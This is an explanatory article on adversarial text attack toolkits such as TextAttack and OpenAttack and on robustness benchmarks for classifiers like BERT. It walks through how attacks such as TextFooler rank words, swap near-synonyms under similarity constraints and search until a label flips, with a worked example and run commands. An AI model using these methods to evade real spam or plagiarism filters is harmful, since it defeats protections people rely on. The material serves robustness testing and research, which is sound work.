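# Text attack toolkits and robustness benchmarks for language models

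## What a robustness test of a text model measures

Text attack toolkits are software libraries that automatically alter a text until a language-processing model gets it wrong. Robustness benchmarks are collections of texts that researchers have already altered for the same purpose. Both measure how well a model's accuracy holds up when someone deliberately changes the input without changing the correct answer. The problem predates these tools, and *TCAB* (2022), a large dataset of such attacks, traces it to spammers who began evading spam filters nearly twenty years earlier.

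### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most of this work concerns text classifiers, which are programs that take a text and return one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative for a film review, or one of four news topics. Some classifiers take a pair of sentences and label the relation between them, for instance whether the second follows from the first. A classifier usually computes a confidence score for each label and returns the label with the highest score.

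Since about 2018, the usual way to build a text classifier has been to start from a pretrained transformer, a kind of neural network already trained at length on ordinary text. The standard example in this literature is BERT, which Google trained largely by hiding words in sentences and having the network predict them. To make BERT sort reviews, a researcher adds a small output layer with one output per label and continues the training on labelled examples, which adjusts the network's weights to the task. This second stage, called fine-tuning, needs little data compared with the first. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a BERT of 110 million weights on about 9,000 sentences from film reviews, and the resulting model labelled 86.0% of their test sentences correctly.

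The same paper introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A BERT-based classifier labeled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After TextFooler changed "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier labeled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

The second sentence is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gets it wrong even though people would say its correct label has not changed. If the attack had replaced "perfect" with "dreadful", the classifier would have been right to change its answer, and the tester would have learned nothing about its robustness.

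A program cannot consult a person at every step, so attacks use a stand-in for the second half. Jin and colleagues write the classifier as a function F from texts to labels and require of an altered text X′ that

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a computed similarity between the altered and the original text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a minimum that the attacker sets. The assumption is that texts close in meaning share a label. Usually they do, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give a case where they do not. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct label. They also point out why text needs such a rule at all. An attacker can change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that no viewer notices, whereas two different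 strings of words are never quite indistinguishable. Somebody therefore has to decide how much difference is tolerable.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker may have more or less access to the model under attack, or victim model, and a test result holds only for the level of access the tester assumed.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. The gradients show how a small change in the numbers that represent each word would raise the model's error. A single backward pass through the network computes them for every word in the text.

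An attacker without the model's weights can still send it texts and see its output, which is called black-box access. If the output includes confidence scores, the attacker can use them to choose which words to change. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, measures how far the score of the correct label falls, and starts by replacing the words that caused the largest falls. When Jin and colleagues used it against BERT on film-review sentences of about 20 words, it took an average of 166 calls to the model per sentence. If the model returns only labels, the search is harder because the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until the label flips. The documentation of OpenAttack, a toolkit from 2021, also lists blind attacks, which use no feedback from the model.

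An attacker who lacks the necessary access to a model can build or borrow a surrogate, attack that, and try the resulting texts on the target. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) describes attackers who query a model repeatedly to train a replica of it. How well a surrogate attack works depends on transferability, the degree to which texts made to fool one model also fool another.

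### Why shared tools appeared in 2020

By 2020 researchers had published many attacks but had almost no way to rank them. Morris and colleagues write in the TextAttack paper that each attack had its own code, and that researchers tested the attacks on different samples of data and against different victim models. Anyone who wanted an older attack as a baseline often had to rewrite it, sometimes without source code and with small details missing from the publication. If one paper reported a success rate of 95% and another reported 85%, the difference could come from a better attack, a weaker victim, an easier sample of texts or a mistake in the rewritten code.

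TextAttack builds every attack from four interchangeable components: a goal function, constraints, a transformation and a search method. It includes 16 published attacks rebuilt in this way and 82 trained models to run them on. OpenAttack followed a year later with a looser design. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of attacks on Tibetan text, still starts its review of the available frameworks with these two.

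Two researchers using the same code can run the same attack on the same model but still report the outcome differently.

### Three figures and their denominators

Suppose a tester has 100 labelled texts, and the model labels 90 of them correctly. The attacker skips the 10 that the model already gets wrong and works on the other 90. For 60 of these, the attack finds an altered version that the model gets wrong.

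| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy: share of unaltered texts that the model labels correctly | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack: share of all texts still labelled correctly after the attack | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Attack success rate, over the texts that the model first got right | 60 of 90 | 67% |
| Attack success rate, over all texts | 60 of 100 | 60% |

The last two rows describe the same attack on the same model. If the attack success rate is calculated with the third row's denominator, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, here 0.90 × (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.30. A reader can therefore check a published table by calculating any one of these figures from the other two. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, which is a success rate of 74.5 /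 86.0, or 86.6%.

Dividing the number of successful attacks by the total number of texts makes poor classifiers look robust. If a model labels only 50 of 100 texts correctly and an attack fools it on all 50, its accuracy under attack is zero, yet the success rate over all texts is only 50%.

Published definitions do not always settle which denominator is in use. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, divide by "all texts attempted", which could mean either. Their numbers give the answer. For an undefended BERT under TextFooler they report a clean accuracy of 94.5%, an accuracy under attack of 19.1% and a success rate of 79.6%. Division by the texts first labelled correctly gives 79.8%, and division by all texts gives 75.4%, so they evidently left out the texts that the model had wrong from the start. (The remaining 0.2 points may mean that the clean accuracy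 comes from a larger set of texts than the attack.)

Other papers divide by the number of altered texts instead of the number of originals. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) uses all perturbed sequences, and the survey by Goyal and colleagues uses the total number of adversarial samples generated. This can matter when an attack has strict constraints. If the attack in the invented example had found no permissible change for 15 of the 90 texts, it would have produced 75 altered texts, and 60 of 75 is 80%. Papers could therefore report the same run as 60%, 67% or 80%.

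Accuracy under attack stays at 30% throughout, which makes it the safer figure for comparing models. Clean accuracy is still needed alongside it, because a model that falls from 90% to 30% has a different problem from one that falls from 35% to 30%.

### Fresh attacks and fixed test sets

All of these figures require running an attack on the model being tested. The alternative is to give every model the same stored set of altered texts and count the correct labels. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between toolkits and benchmark datasets, and introduces a benchmark dataset called AdvGLUE.

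A fresh attack searches for the weak points of the model being tested, and if one replacement word fails, it tries another. But its outputs are counted without anyone having read them, and many are invalid. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 adults, who gave the correct label to 71.86% of the texts from nine word-level attacks and 88.78% of the unaltered originals. Participants disagreed with some labels even before any attack, so the alterations account for roughly 17 points of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that around 90% of the texts their attacks generated were invalid or ambiguous. They used other attacks and tasks, and a stricter standard that required at least four of five annotators to agree with one another and with the original label. Both results show that a tester cannot assume an attack's outputs are valid without checking them.

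Invalid texts make a model look less robust than it is. Suppose readers check the 60 successful attacks in the invented example and find that 15 of the alterations changed the sentiment of the review. The model was not wrong about those 15, so accuracy under attack rises from 30% to 45% and the success rate falls from 67% to 50%. This correction is rough, because an attack that rejected those 15 alterations might have gone on to find valid ones for some of the same reviews.

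Attacks also distort the text more for some models than for others. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on short news texts against BERT and an older, simpler convolutional network. It changed 15.2% of the words on average to fool the convolutional network and 22.0% to fool BERT. The computed similarity to the original texts was 0.76 for the convolutional network and 0.57 for BERT. When a model is harder to fool, the search has to change the text more, so more of the failures counted against that model are likely to be spurious.

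A fixed test set avoids this. People can read every text once, discard the bad ones, and give the rest to every model, so that a difference in score comes from the models and not from the texts. But the set does not adapt to the model being tested. Its texts had to be made against some model, and the automatic attacks in AdvGLUE used surrogates from the BERT family. A later model may score well because it is robust, or because the surrogates did not share its weaknesses. A good score on a fixed set is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, though a bad score is hard to dismiss if the texts were checked carefully.

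Fresh attacks err in the flattering direction too. When a search finds nothing, a better search might still have found something.

### What a tester has to settle

Which alterations count in a robustness test depends on who the attacker is supposed to be. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, by Morris and colleagues, contrasts someone who wants to slip a plagiarised essay past a detector, and so needs correct grammar, with someone distributing pirated documents, whose readers know the file has been tampered with and don't mind as long as they can follow it. The choice of which alterations to allow can affect the result more than anything else in the test. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until human judges agreed that the meaning survived, its success rate against BERT on film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural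 Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that weaker constraints raise attack success but produce worse examples.

An attacker's effort mostly means its query budget, the number of times an attack may call the victim model for one input. Morris and colleagues held the constraints at TextFooler's settings and compared its search with a genetic algorithm, which recombines many candidate texts. TextFooler's search succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews with 77 queries each, and the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% with more than 3,200 each. The value of the extra four points depends on whether a real attacker could send thousands of queries unnoticed. Li and colleagues cap the budget at 50 queries per word of the input. Other caps are defensible, but a result without a cap is hard to interpret.

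An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier's label changes while the correct label stays the same. A program can check whether the classifier's label changed, though in jailbreak tests, where a chat model answers in free text, even the equivalent check needs a judge. People have to decide whether the correct label stayed the same, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. Jin and colleagues asked whether the altered sentence was similar to the original and concluded that TextFooler preserves meaning. Morris and colleagues object that readers may call two sentences similar just because they differ in only a few words. They instead asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the 4 that stands for "agree".

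## Specifying an attack in four parts

An attack on a text model searches the many possible alterations of a text for an adversarial example. The TextAttack paper by Morris and colleagues divides this search into four parts. The goal function determines whether an altered text achieves the attacker's aim. The transformation proposes altered texts, and the constraints rule out those that differ too much from the original. The search method determines which proposals to try and in what order. Roth and colleagues organise their survey around the same four parts because many published attacks differ from one another in only one of them.

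### Goal functions

A goal function gives a yes-or-no answer, and also a number that shows how close the altered text is to success. The search method uses the number to tell a promising alteration from a useless one. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write it for a classifier as

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where x′ is the altered text, y is the correct label and F_y(x′) is the model's confidence in that label. The score rises as the model loses confidence in the right answer.

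This score suits an untargeted attack, which succeeds when the model returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a particular wrong label, so its score is the model's confidence in that label. Suppose a classifier sorts news into four topics and the text is a sports report. An untargeted attack can stop when the model answers "business", but an attack targeted at "world news" has to continue. If there are only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same.

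Translation and summarisation models return text rather than labels, so the attacker has to define failure. The seq2sick attack succeeds when the model's new output has no words in common with its original output. Morpheus tries to lower BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with another translation. According to TextAttack's documentation, seq2sick compares the new output with the model's translation of the unaltered text, whereas Morpheus compares it with a reference translation supplied by the tester. Other attacks aim for a specific output. Roth and colleagues describe one in which the attacker changed "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence and the German translation then gave the temperature as 22°C.

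### Transformations and word vectors

A transformation takes a text and returns a list of altered texts, without checking whether they fool the model or keep the original meaning. It can replace, insert, delete or reorder words or characters. Most attacks replace words, and they differ mainly in where the replacements come from.

One source is word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program computes for a word from a large collection of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

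cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of hundreds, and "film" is (3, 1), "movie" is (2, 1) and "ticket" is (1, 3). The similarity of "film" and "movie" is 7 / (√10 × √5), or 0.99, and the similarity of "film" and "ticket" is 6 / (√10 × √10), or 0.60. An attack that replaces "film" with its nearest neighbour would therefore use "movie".

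Ordinary word vectors place "fast" and "slow" close together because the two words occur in much the same contexts, but an attack that replaced one with the other would reverse the meaning. Counter-fitting corrects for this by adjusting trained vectors so that synonyms move together and antonyms move apart. Several attacks, including TextFooler, use counter-fitted vectors. Each word still has only one vector, so a word with two senses can get a substitute that suits the wrong one.

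Attackers can also take substitutes from hand-compiled reference works. WordNet is a lexical database that records which English words are synonyms. HowNet, which covers Chinese and English, breaks each word into small units of meaning called sememes. An attack can exchange words that share a sememe and a part of speech. Looking up a word in these sources doesn't show which sense a sentence uses either. If a list gives "luminous" as a synonym for "bright", an attack may change "a bright student" to "a luminous student".

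An attack can hide a word and use a masked language model such as BERT to predict substitutes from the surrounding words. Roth and colleagues judge these substitutes to be generally better and note that the model seldom suggests rare words, which would look suspicious. The method is slower, and the attack can't store a word's substitutes for reuse because they depend on the sentence. A word that fits the gap may also have the wrong meaning. Both "great" and "awful" fit in "The film was ___", so this transformation depends heavily on the constraints.

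Character edits insert, delete or swap letters, or replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key. They can also use a homoglyph, a character that looks like another, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". The model no longer recognises the word, but a human reader mentally corrects the change or doesn't notice it.

All these transformations work without access to the victim model's weights. HotFlip, a white-box attack, uses the model's gradients to pick the replacement words that should raise its error most.

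### Constraints and sentence encoders

A constraint is a yes-or-no test of an altered text against the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* (Morris et al.) illustrates four kinds with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates a constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" violates one on grammar. Writing "5umm3r's" and garbling "compare" violates a constraint on overlap, which limits how much the spelling may change. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and is grammatical, but it violates a constraint against suspicious text because a reader would suspect tampering.

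Overlap is the easiest to compute. A program can measure the share of words that changed, or the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. To preserve grammar, attacks usually require a substitute to have the same part of speech as the word it replaces. Some also run a rule-based grammar checker, or use a language model to reject words that are improbable in context.

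To preserve meaning, an attack can set a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the old and new words. This check doesn't account for the rest of the sentence, so many attacks add a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector of fixed length. The attack encodes the original and altered sentences and measures the angle between their vectors. TextFooler uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. On a standard set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, its scores have a correlation of 0.782 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A BERT model trained for the same purpose reaches 0.865.

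Other constraints mark words as off limits before the attack changes anything. Most attacks do not change stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "with") or change the same word twice. In tasks with sentence pairs, an attack may alter only one of the two sentences. The stopword list can protect meaning as well as grammar. The list in TextAttack's version of TextFooler includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't remove a negation by replacing one of these words. It also includes "empty" and "hundred", though the reason is less clear.

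### The search space

The transformation and the constraints together determine which altered texts an attack may use. Let T(x) stand for any text that the transformation can produce from the original x, in one step or several, and let C_1 to C_m be the constraints. Yoo and colleagues define the search space as

S(x) = { T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) holds for every j from 1 to m }.

The attack succeeds if it finds a text in S(x) that meets the goal. Weaker constraints raise success rates because they make S(x) larger, and so more likely to contain such a text.

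Even a strict search space can be huge. Take a text of W words, each with T permissible substitutes (T is now a number, not the transformation). For every word the attacker can keep the original or use one of the T substitutes, which makes T + 1 options. The choices multiply across the W words, and one combination is the unaltered text, so the number of altered texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1.

A sentence of 20 words with 8 substitutes each has 9^20 − 1 possible altered versions, or about 1.2 × 10^19. Trying them all at a thousand model calls per second would take about 385 million years, and each additional word would multiply that time by nine. Constraints on the whole sentence rule out some combinations, but not nearly enough to make an exhaustive search practical.

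Search methods try a tiny part of this space. Greedy search tries every substitute at every position, keeps the single change that raises the score most, and repeats from the new text. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts each round. Greedy search with word importance ranking first estimates how much each word affects the model's output, then goes through the words from most to least important, fixing the choice for each word before moving to the next. For the 20-word sentence, it needs at most 1 model call for the original, 20 for the ranking and 160 for the substitutes.

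Two other methods work on a population of altered texts. A genetic algorithm changes words in each text and then combines parts of the more successful ones. Particle swarm optimisation moves each text towards the best version of it found so far and towards the best in the population. The choice of method depends largely on the query budget.

### TextFooler in its parts

TextFooler uses all four parts in a fairly typical way. These are the settings in TextAttack's version:

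| Part | Choice | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Untargeted classification | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | Replace a word with a neighbour by counter-fitted word vectors | The 50 nearest words |
| Constraints before any change | Leave some words alone | No stopwords, no word twice, and in premise–hypothesis pairs only the hypothesis |
| Constraint on word meaning | Cosine similarity of the two words | At least 0.5 |
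| Constraint on grammar | Same part of speech | Nouns and verbs may replace each other |
| Constraint on sentence meaning | Universal Sentence Encoder | Angular similarity of at least 0.841, over a window of 15 words |
| Search method | Greedy search with word importance ranking | Rank words by deleting each in turn |

A minimum cosine of 0.5 allows angles of up to 60 degrees, which is a generous limit for synonyms. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 in their paper, but TextAttack's developers found 0.5 in the paper's released code. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians. A minimum of 0.841 allows angles of up to half a radian, or about 29 degrees.

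TextFooler's sentence encoder compares each new text with the text just before the latest replacement, not with the original. Three replacements close together could therefore turn the sentence vector by up to 86 degrees in total, even if each one stayed within the limit. TextFooler departs here from the definition of S(x), in which every constraint refers to the original.

### TextFooler on one sentence

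Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "A funny film with a clever script" positive with a confidence of 0.95. The scores and similarities in this example are invented. The attack first deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence falls.

| Word deleted | Confidence in "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| funny | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.00 |
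| a | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| clever | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| script | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The fall in confidence is the word's importance score. If deleting a word had changed the label, TextFooler would also have added the rise in confidence for the new label, ranking that word higher. After TextFooler drops the stopwords "a" and "with", the ranking is "clever", "funny", "script", "film".

The attack then looks up the neighbours of "clever". It would normally find up to 50, but five are enough to show the procedure.

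| Substitute for "clever" | Word similarity (minimum 0.5) | Part of speech | Sentence similarity (minimum 0.841) | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smart | 0.78 | adjective | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| cunning | 0.66 | adjective | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| cleverly | 0.62 | adverb: discard | – | – |
| calculating | 0.55 | adjective | 0.81: discard | – |
| quick | 0.42: discard | – | – | – |

Only "smart" and "cunning" pass every constraint, so the attack sends the model those two versions. Neither changes the label. The attack keeps "cunning", which lowers the confidence more. The sentence is now "A funny film with a cunning script", and the model's confidence is 0.61. The attack then tries to replace "funny".

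| Substitute for "funny" | Word similarity | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amusing | 0.83 | adjective | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| comical | 0.74 | adjective | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| laughable | 0.61 | adjective | 0.88 | 0.21 |

This time all three pass, and both "comical" and "laughable" bring the confidence below one half, so the label changes to negative. When several substitutes succeed, TextFooler uses the one with the highest sentence similarity. The result is "A comical film with a cunning script", and the attack stops without changing "script" or "film". The attack has called the model 13 times: once for the original, seven times for the deletions and five times for substitutes.

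A slightly different search procedure would have produced a different sentence. The general version described by Yoo and colleagues always takes the best-scoring substitute, here "laughable". Most readers would take "a laughable film" as an insult, so the classifier's new label would have been correct.

The sentence encoder also affects the result. TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the sentence check for texts shorter than its 15-word window, and this text has seven words, so "calculating" would have reached the model. If the model's confidence had then fallen to, say, 0.38, the attack would have stopped after one replacement and returned "A funny film with a calculating script", which some readers would take as a criticism.

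### Five recipes and their parts

TextAttack stores published attacks as recipes, ready-made combinations of the four parts. All five recipes in this table also leave stopwords unchanged and never change a word twice.

| Recipe | Goal function | Transformation | Other constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Any wrong label | Neighbours by counter-fitted word vectors | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence encoder | Greedy with word importance ranking |
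| BAE | Any wrong label | Predictions of a masked language model | Part of speech, sentence encoder | Greedy with word importance ranking |
| DeepWordBug | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Character edits | Edit distance | Greedy with word importance ranking |
| PSO | Any wrong label | HowNet substitutes | None on the wording of the result | Particle swarm optimisation |
| seq2sick | No output word in common with the original output | Neighbours by counter-fitted word vectors | Edit distance | Greedy with word importance ranking |

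BAE differs from TextFooler mainly in taking its substitutes from a masked language model. It has no word-vector constraint, so only the sentence encoder can reject a substitute such as "awful" for "great". PSO relies on HowNet for words with the right meaning and does not check the finished sentence.

Because the parts are separate, a researcher can build a new attack by replacing one of them. Morris and colleagues give the example of turning TextFooler into an attack on translation models by changing only its goal function, for instance to the one from seq2sick. A researcher could also keep TextFooler's goal function and search method but take substitute words from WordNet.

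Replacing a part also shows what it contributes. The tightened TextFooler that succeeded on only 10.6% of film reviews had higher similarity thresholds and an added grammar checker. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues removed its constraints one at a time and reran the attack. It succeeded on 11.6% of reviews without the grammar checker, 28.7% without the sentence encoder, and 52.9% without the word-vector constraint. The word-vector constraint therefore lowered the success rate the most. An experiment that changed several parts at once could not have shown this, and TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing whole recipes for the same reason.

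Some combinations need extra care. A word-vector constraint requires every substitute to have a vector, but substitutes from WordNet and HowNet may not have one, so Yoo and colleagues dropped the constraint for those two sources. They also had to add a constraint check to the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation. The original code for both methods combined parts of two texts without checking whether the result still met the constraints, so the search could leave the search space.

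Occasionally, part of a published attack does not fit the four-part structure. PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, originally also swapped names of people and places. TextAttack's version omits this step because the swaps require the whole dataset and its correct labels in advance.

### Where automatic constraints fail

Automatic constraints measure distances between vectors and compare parts of speech, which only partly matches how a reader would judge the text. Morris and colleagues show a film review that passed every constraint even though TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". The part-of-speech check doesn't guarantee correct grammar either. In another review, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". Morris and colleagues also ran a grammar checker on TextFooler's outputs and found that half had more errors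 than the original text.

Stricter thresholds help preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people to judge altered texts at various settings and arrived at a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. The word threshold reduces the maximum angle between word vectors from 60 degrees to about 26. On three sets of reviews, the average rating for preserving meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, where 4 means "agree". Because these are averages, some altered texts presumably still changed the meaning.

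It is harder to automate a check for whether a text looks suspicious. TextAttack has classes of constraints for overlap, grammar and meaning, but none for whether a text looks tampered with. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* treats this as a separate question from whether the label survives, and measures how strongly readers suspect that a text has been altered. Their suspicion depends on the setting. A sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework would look strange in an academic paper, and no threshold on a vector can account for that. With TextFooler's original constraints, people could tell altered reviews from real ones 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints, the figure was still 58.8%.

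### Rewriting whole sentences

The four parts suit attacks that change a text one word or character at a time. An attacker can also rewrite a whole sentence, for example by translating it into another language and back. This formally counts as a transformation, since a paraphrasing program takes a text and returns a list of altered ones, but the other parts then play a much smaller role. There is no word to rank and no small change to build on, so the search may just generate many paraphrases and try each one. The count (T + 1)^W − 1 no longer applies, because the number of possible rewritings does not depend on a fixed list of substitutes.

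The constraints also fit paraphrases less well. A good paraphrase may share few words with the original, so a limit on edit distance or on the proportion of changed words would reject it. Part-of-speech checks compare an original word with its replacement, and a rewritten sentence may not have such pairs. The check on meaning then depends almost entirely on the sentence encoder.

Some sentence-level attacks don't preserve the meaning of the text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) includes attacks that insert or delete entire sentences, and notes that these take longer than changing words or characters. One of its examples is a study by Jia and Liang of whether a distorted sentence in a paragraph can make a question-answering model give a wrong answer. Adding a sentence about something else changes the paragraph's meaning but may not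 change the correct answer to the question. A sentence encoder would compare the meanings of the two paragraphs, but the attacker needs a constraint that checks whether the correct answer has changed, which depends on the question as well as the text.

In 2020 Yoo and colleagues wrote that researchers had not studied phrase and sentence rewriting extensively, and they limited their own experiments to replacing words. Roth and colleagues similarly limited their survey, although they consider the framework broadly applicable to other kinds of attack. OpenAttack includes sentence-level attacks, which *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) lists among the toolkit's differences from TextAttack.

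## Choosing and running a toolkit

After specifying an attack, a tester needs software that sends texts to the model, checks the constraints and counts the results. The two general-purpose libraries for this are TextAttack and OpenAttack, both open-source Python packages. They share many attacks, so the choice depends mostly on the language of the texts, the kind of alteration and whether the library still installs on a current machine.

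### How TextAttack works with any model

TextAttack's developers wanted it to attack models built with any software. The first version inspected each model to infer how to pass it text. In their paper on the library's design, Morris and colleagues write that this worked but special cases kept turning up. Some models took plain text and had no tokenizer (the program that splits text into the units a model reads), while others expected a table.

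TextAttack interacts with a model only through a model wrapper, a short piece of code that takes a list of texts and returns a list of predictions. It can therefore attack any model that can be wrapped this way, including one running on another company's server. The library includes wrappers for common frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn. White-box attacks such as HotFlip also need the wrapper to return gradients.

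The wrapper should contain the whole system that people will use. Suppose a spam filter corrects spelling before it classifies a message. If the tester wraps only the classifier, misspelling attacks will succeed in the test but may fail against the real filter.

Older attack code often split a text into tokens and threw the original away, which damaged capitals and punctuation. It could also replace part of a word as if it were a whole word. The TextAttack paper by Morris and colleagues gives the example of "aren't" turning into "aren'too". TextAttack stores each text as an object called AttackedText, which keeps the original alongside the list of words. When an attack replaces a word, the object puts the new word into the original text and leaves the rest unchanged.

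TextAttack also keeps a cache of the model's answers, because a search often returns to a text it has already tried. Morris and colleagues measured the effect by attacking a BERT model on 100 film-review sentences:

| Search method | Average queries per sentence | Answered from the cache | Left for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 1,029 | 736 | 293 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 3,745 | 3,080 | 665 |

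The TextAttack paper reports that caching makes the genetic algorithm five times as fast. This speedup is larger than the 3.5-fold drop in model calls in the table, perhaps because the cache also records whether each text passed the constraints. Anyone publishing a query count should state whether it includes repeated queries, since a real attacker could also cache the model's outputs.

Caching relies on the model always giving the same answer to the same text. If the wrapped model's output is partly random, as is usual with chat models, the cache will repeat the first answer and hide the variation.

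### One run, from installation to results

TextAttack's *Installation* recommends a virtual environment, a separate set of packages that can't clash with those of other projects. The command to install the library is

`pip install textattack[tensorflow]`

The part in brackets adds TensorFlow, which TextFooler requires but the basic installation leaves out. A GPU is optional but makes attacks much faster.

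The tester can then start an attack with one line, here an example from TextAttack's *Generating adversarial examples for NLP models*:

`textattack attack --recipe textfooler --model bert-base-uncased-mr --num-examples 100`

This command runs TextFooler on 100 film reviews against one of the library's own BERT models. TextAttack downloads the model and finds the matching dataset. To test a different model, the tester writes a short file that loads it and passes the file's name with `--model-from-file`. A similar option loads a list of texts and labels. The tester can also name the four parts of an attack separately instead of using a recipe. One example in the documentation combines beam search with counter-fitted word vectors and allows at most two changed words.

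Model names are worth checking before copying a command. The same documentation describes one example as an attack on a model that detects paraphrased questions, but the command loads a model trained on CoLA, a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical.

During the run, the program prints each original text with its altered version and the model's confidence in its label for each. It then prints a summary. A tutorial by TextAttack fine-tunes a classifier on film reviews, attacks it with TextFooler and gets this result:

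| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Reviews attacked successfully | 83 |
| Reviews on which the attack failed | 1 |
| Reviews skipped | 16 |
| Clean accuracy | 84.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 1.0% |
| Success rate | 98.81% |
| Words changed per review, on average | 13.68% |
| Length of a review, on average | 18.45 words |
| Model calls per review, on average | 80.13 |

An attack fails if the search runs out of options before fooling the model. Either the model withstood every alteration or the constraints left few to try, and the summary does not show which. TextAttack skips texts that the model already mislabels and leaves them out of the success rate, which here is 83 of 84.

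The printed texts give reason to doubt the 1.0%. In one attack that the summary counts as successful, TextFooler turned an "enormously enjoyable, high-adrenaline documentary" into "enormously droll, high-adrenaline paperwork". In another, it changed "highly professional" to "excessively professional", which is closer to a criticism, so the model was arguably right to change its answer.

The last 49 reviews in the log are all positive, probably because the dataset stores positive reviews together and the program took them in order. If the first 51 are also positive, the run never tested whether an attack can make the model label a negative review as positive. Shuffling the dataset before sampling avoids this.

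TextAttack can save the results as a text file, a CSV file or a web page, and the summary as JSON. The tester should keep the individual texts as well as the summary, because checking whether the alterations were valid requires reading them.

### OpenAttack and the differences that remain

OpenAttack also runs ready-made attacks against a victim model and reports the results. According to the survey by Goyal and colleagues, it has 15 attacks, which work on characters, words or whole sentences. One of the sentence-level attacks, SCPN, paraphrases a text to fit a given grammatical pattern. The library supports Chinese as well as English, and can run an attack in several processes at once, which helps because some attacks are very slow.

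*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* describes TextAttack's architecture as relatively rigorous and OpenAttack's as more flexible. OpenAttack's flexibility suits attacks that rewrite whole sentences, which don't divide neatly into the four parts TextAttack uses. TextAttack's stricter design is better for experiments on the attacks themselves, because a researcher can replace one part at a time.

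Goyal and colleagues present OpenAttack as addressing TextAttack's shortcomings, and *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* lists language support and parallel processing among OpenAttack's advantages. Both differences are now smaller. According to TextAttack's *Releases*, version 0.3.9 extended the library to Chinese. Its `--parallel` option starts a separate process for each graphics processor and divides the texts among them. Since version 0.3.4, TextAttack has also had at least one way to rewrite whole sentences, by translating them into another language and back, but OpenAttack still offers more ready-made sentence-level attacks.

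Either library can in principle handle other languages if someone supplies the resources. Morris and colleagues adapted PWWS to French by replacing the English WordNet with a French one, and used it to attack CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT. This took only a few lines of code, but it required an existing French WordNet. For Tibetan, *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* introduces a separate system in which people help produce the altered texts.

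### Suites that transform without searching

TextFlint and Robustness Gym, both from 2021, mainly apply prepared alterations to a test set, such as typing errors or synonyms, and compare the model's accuracy before and after. TextFlint also has alterations designed for particular tasks. Robustness Gym combines alterations with existing test sets and with scores on subgroups of the data, such as sentences that contain a negation. Both can also run adversarial attacks.

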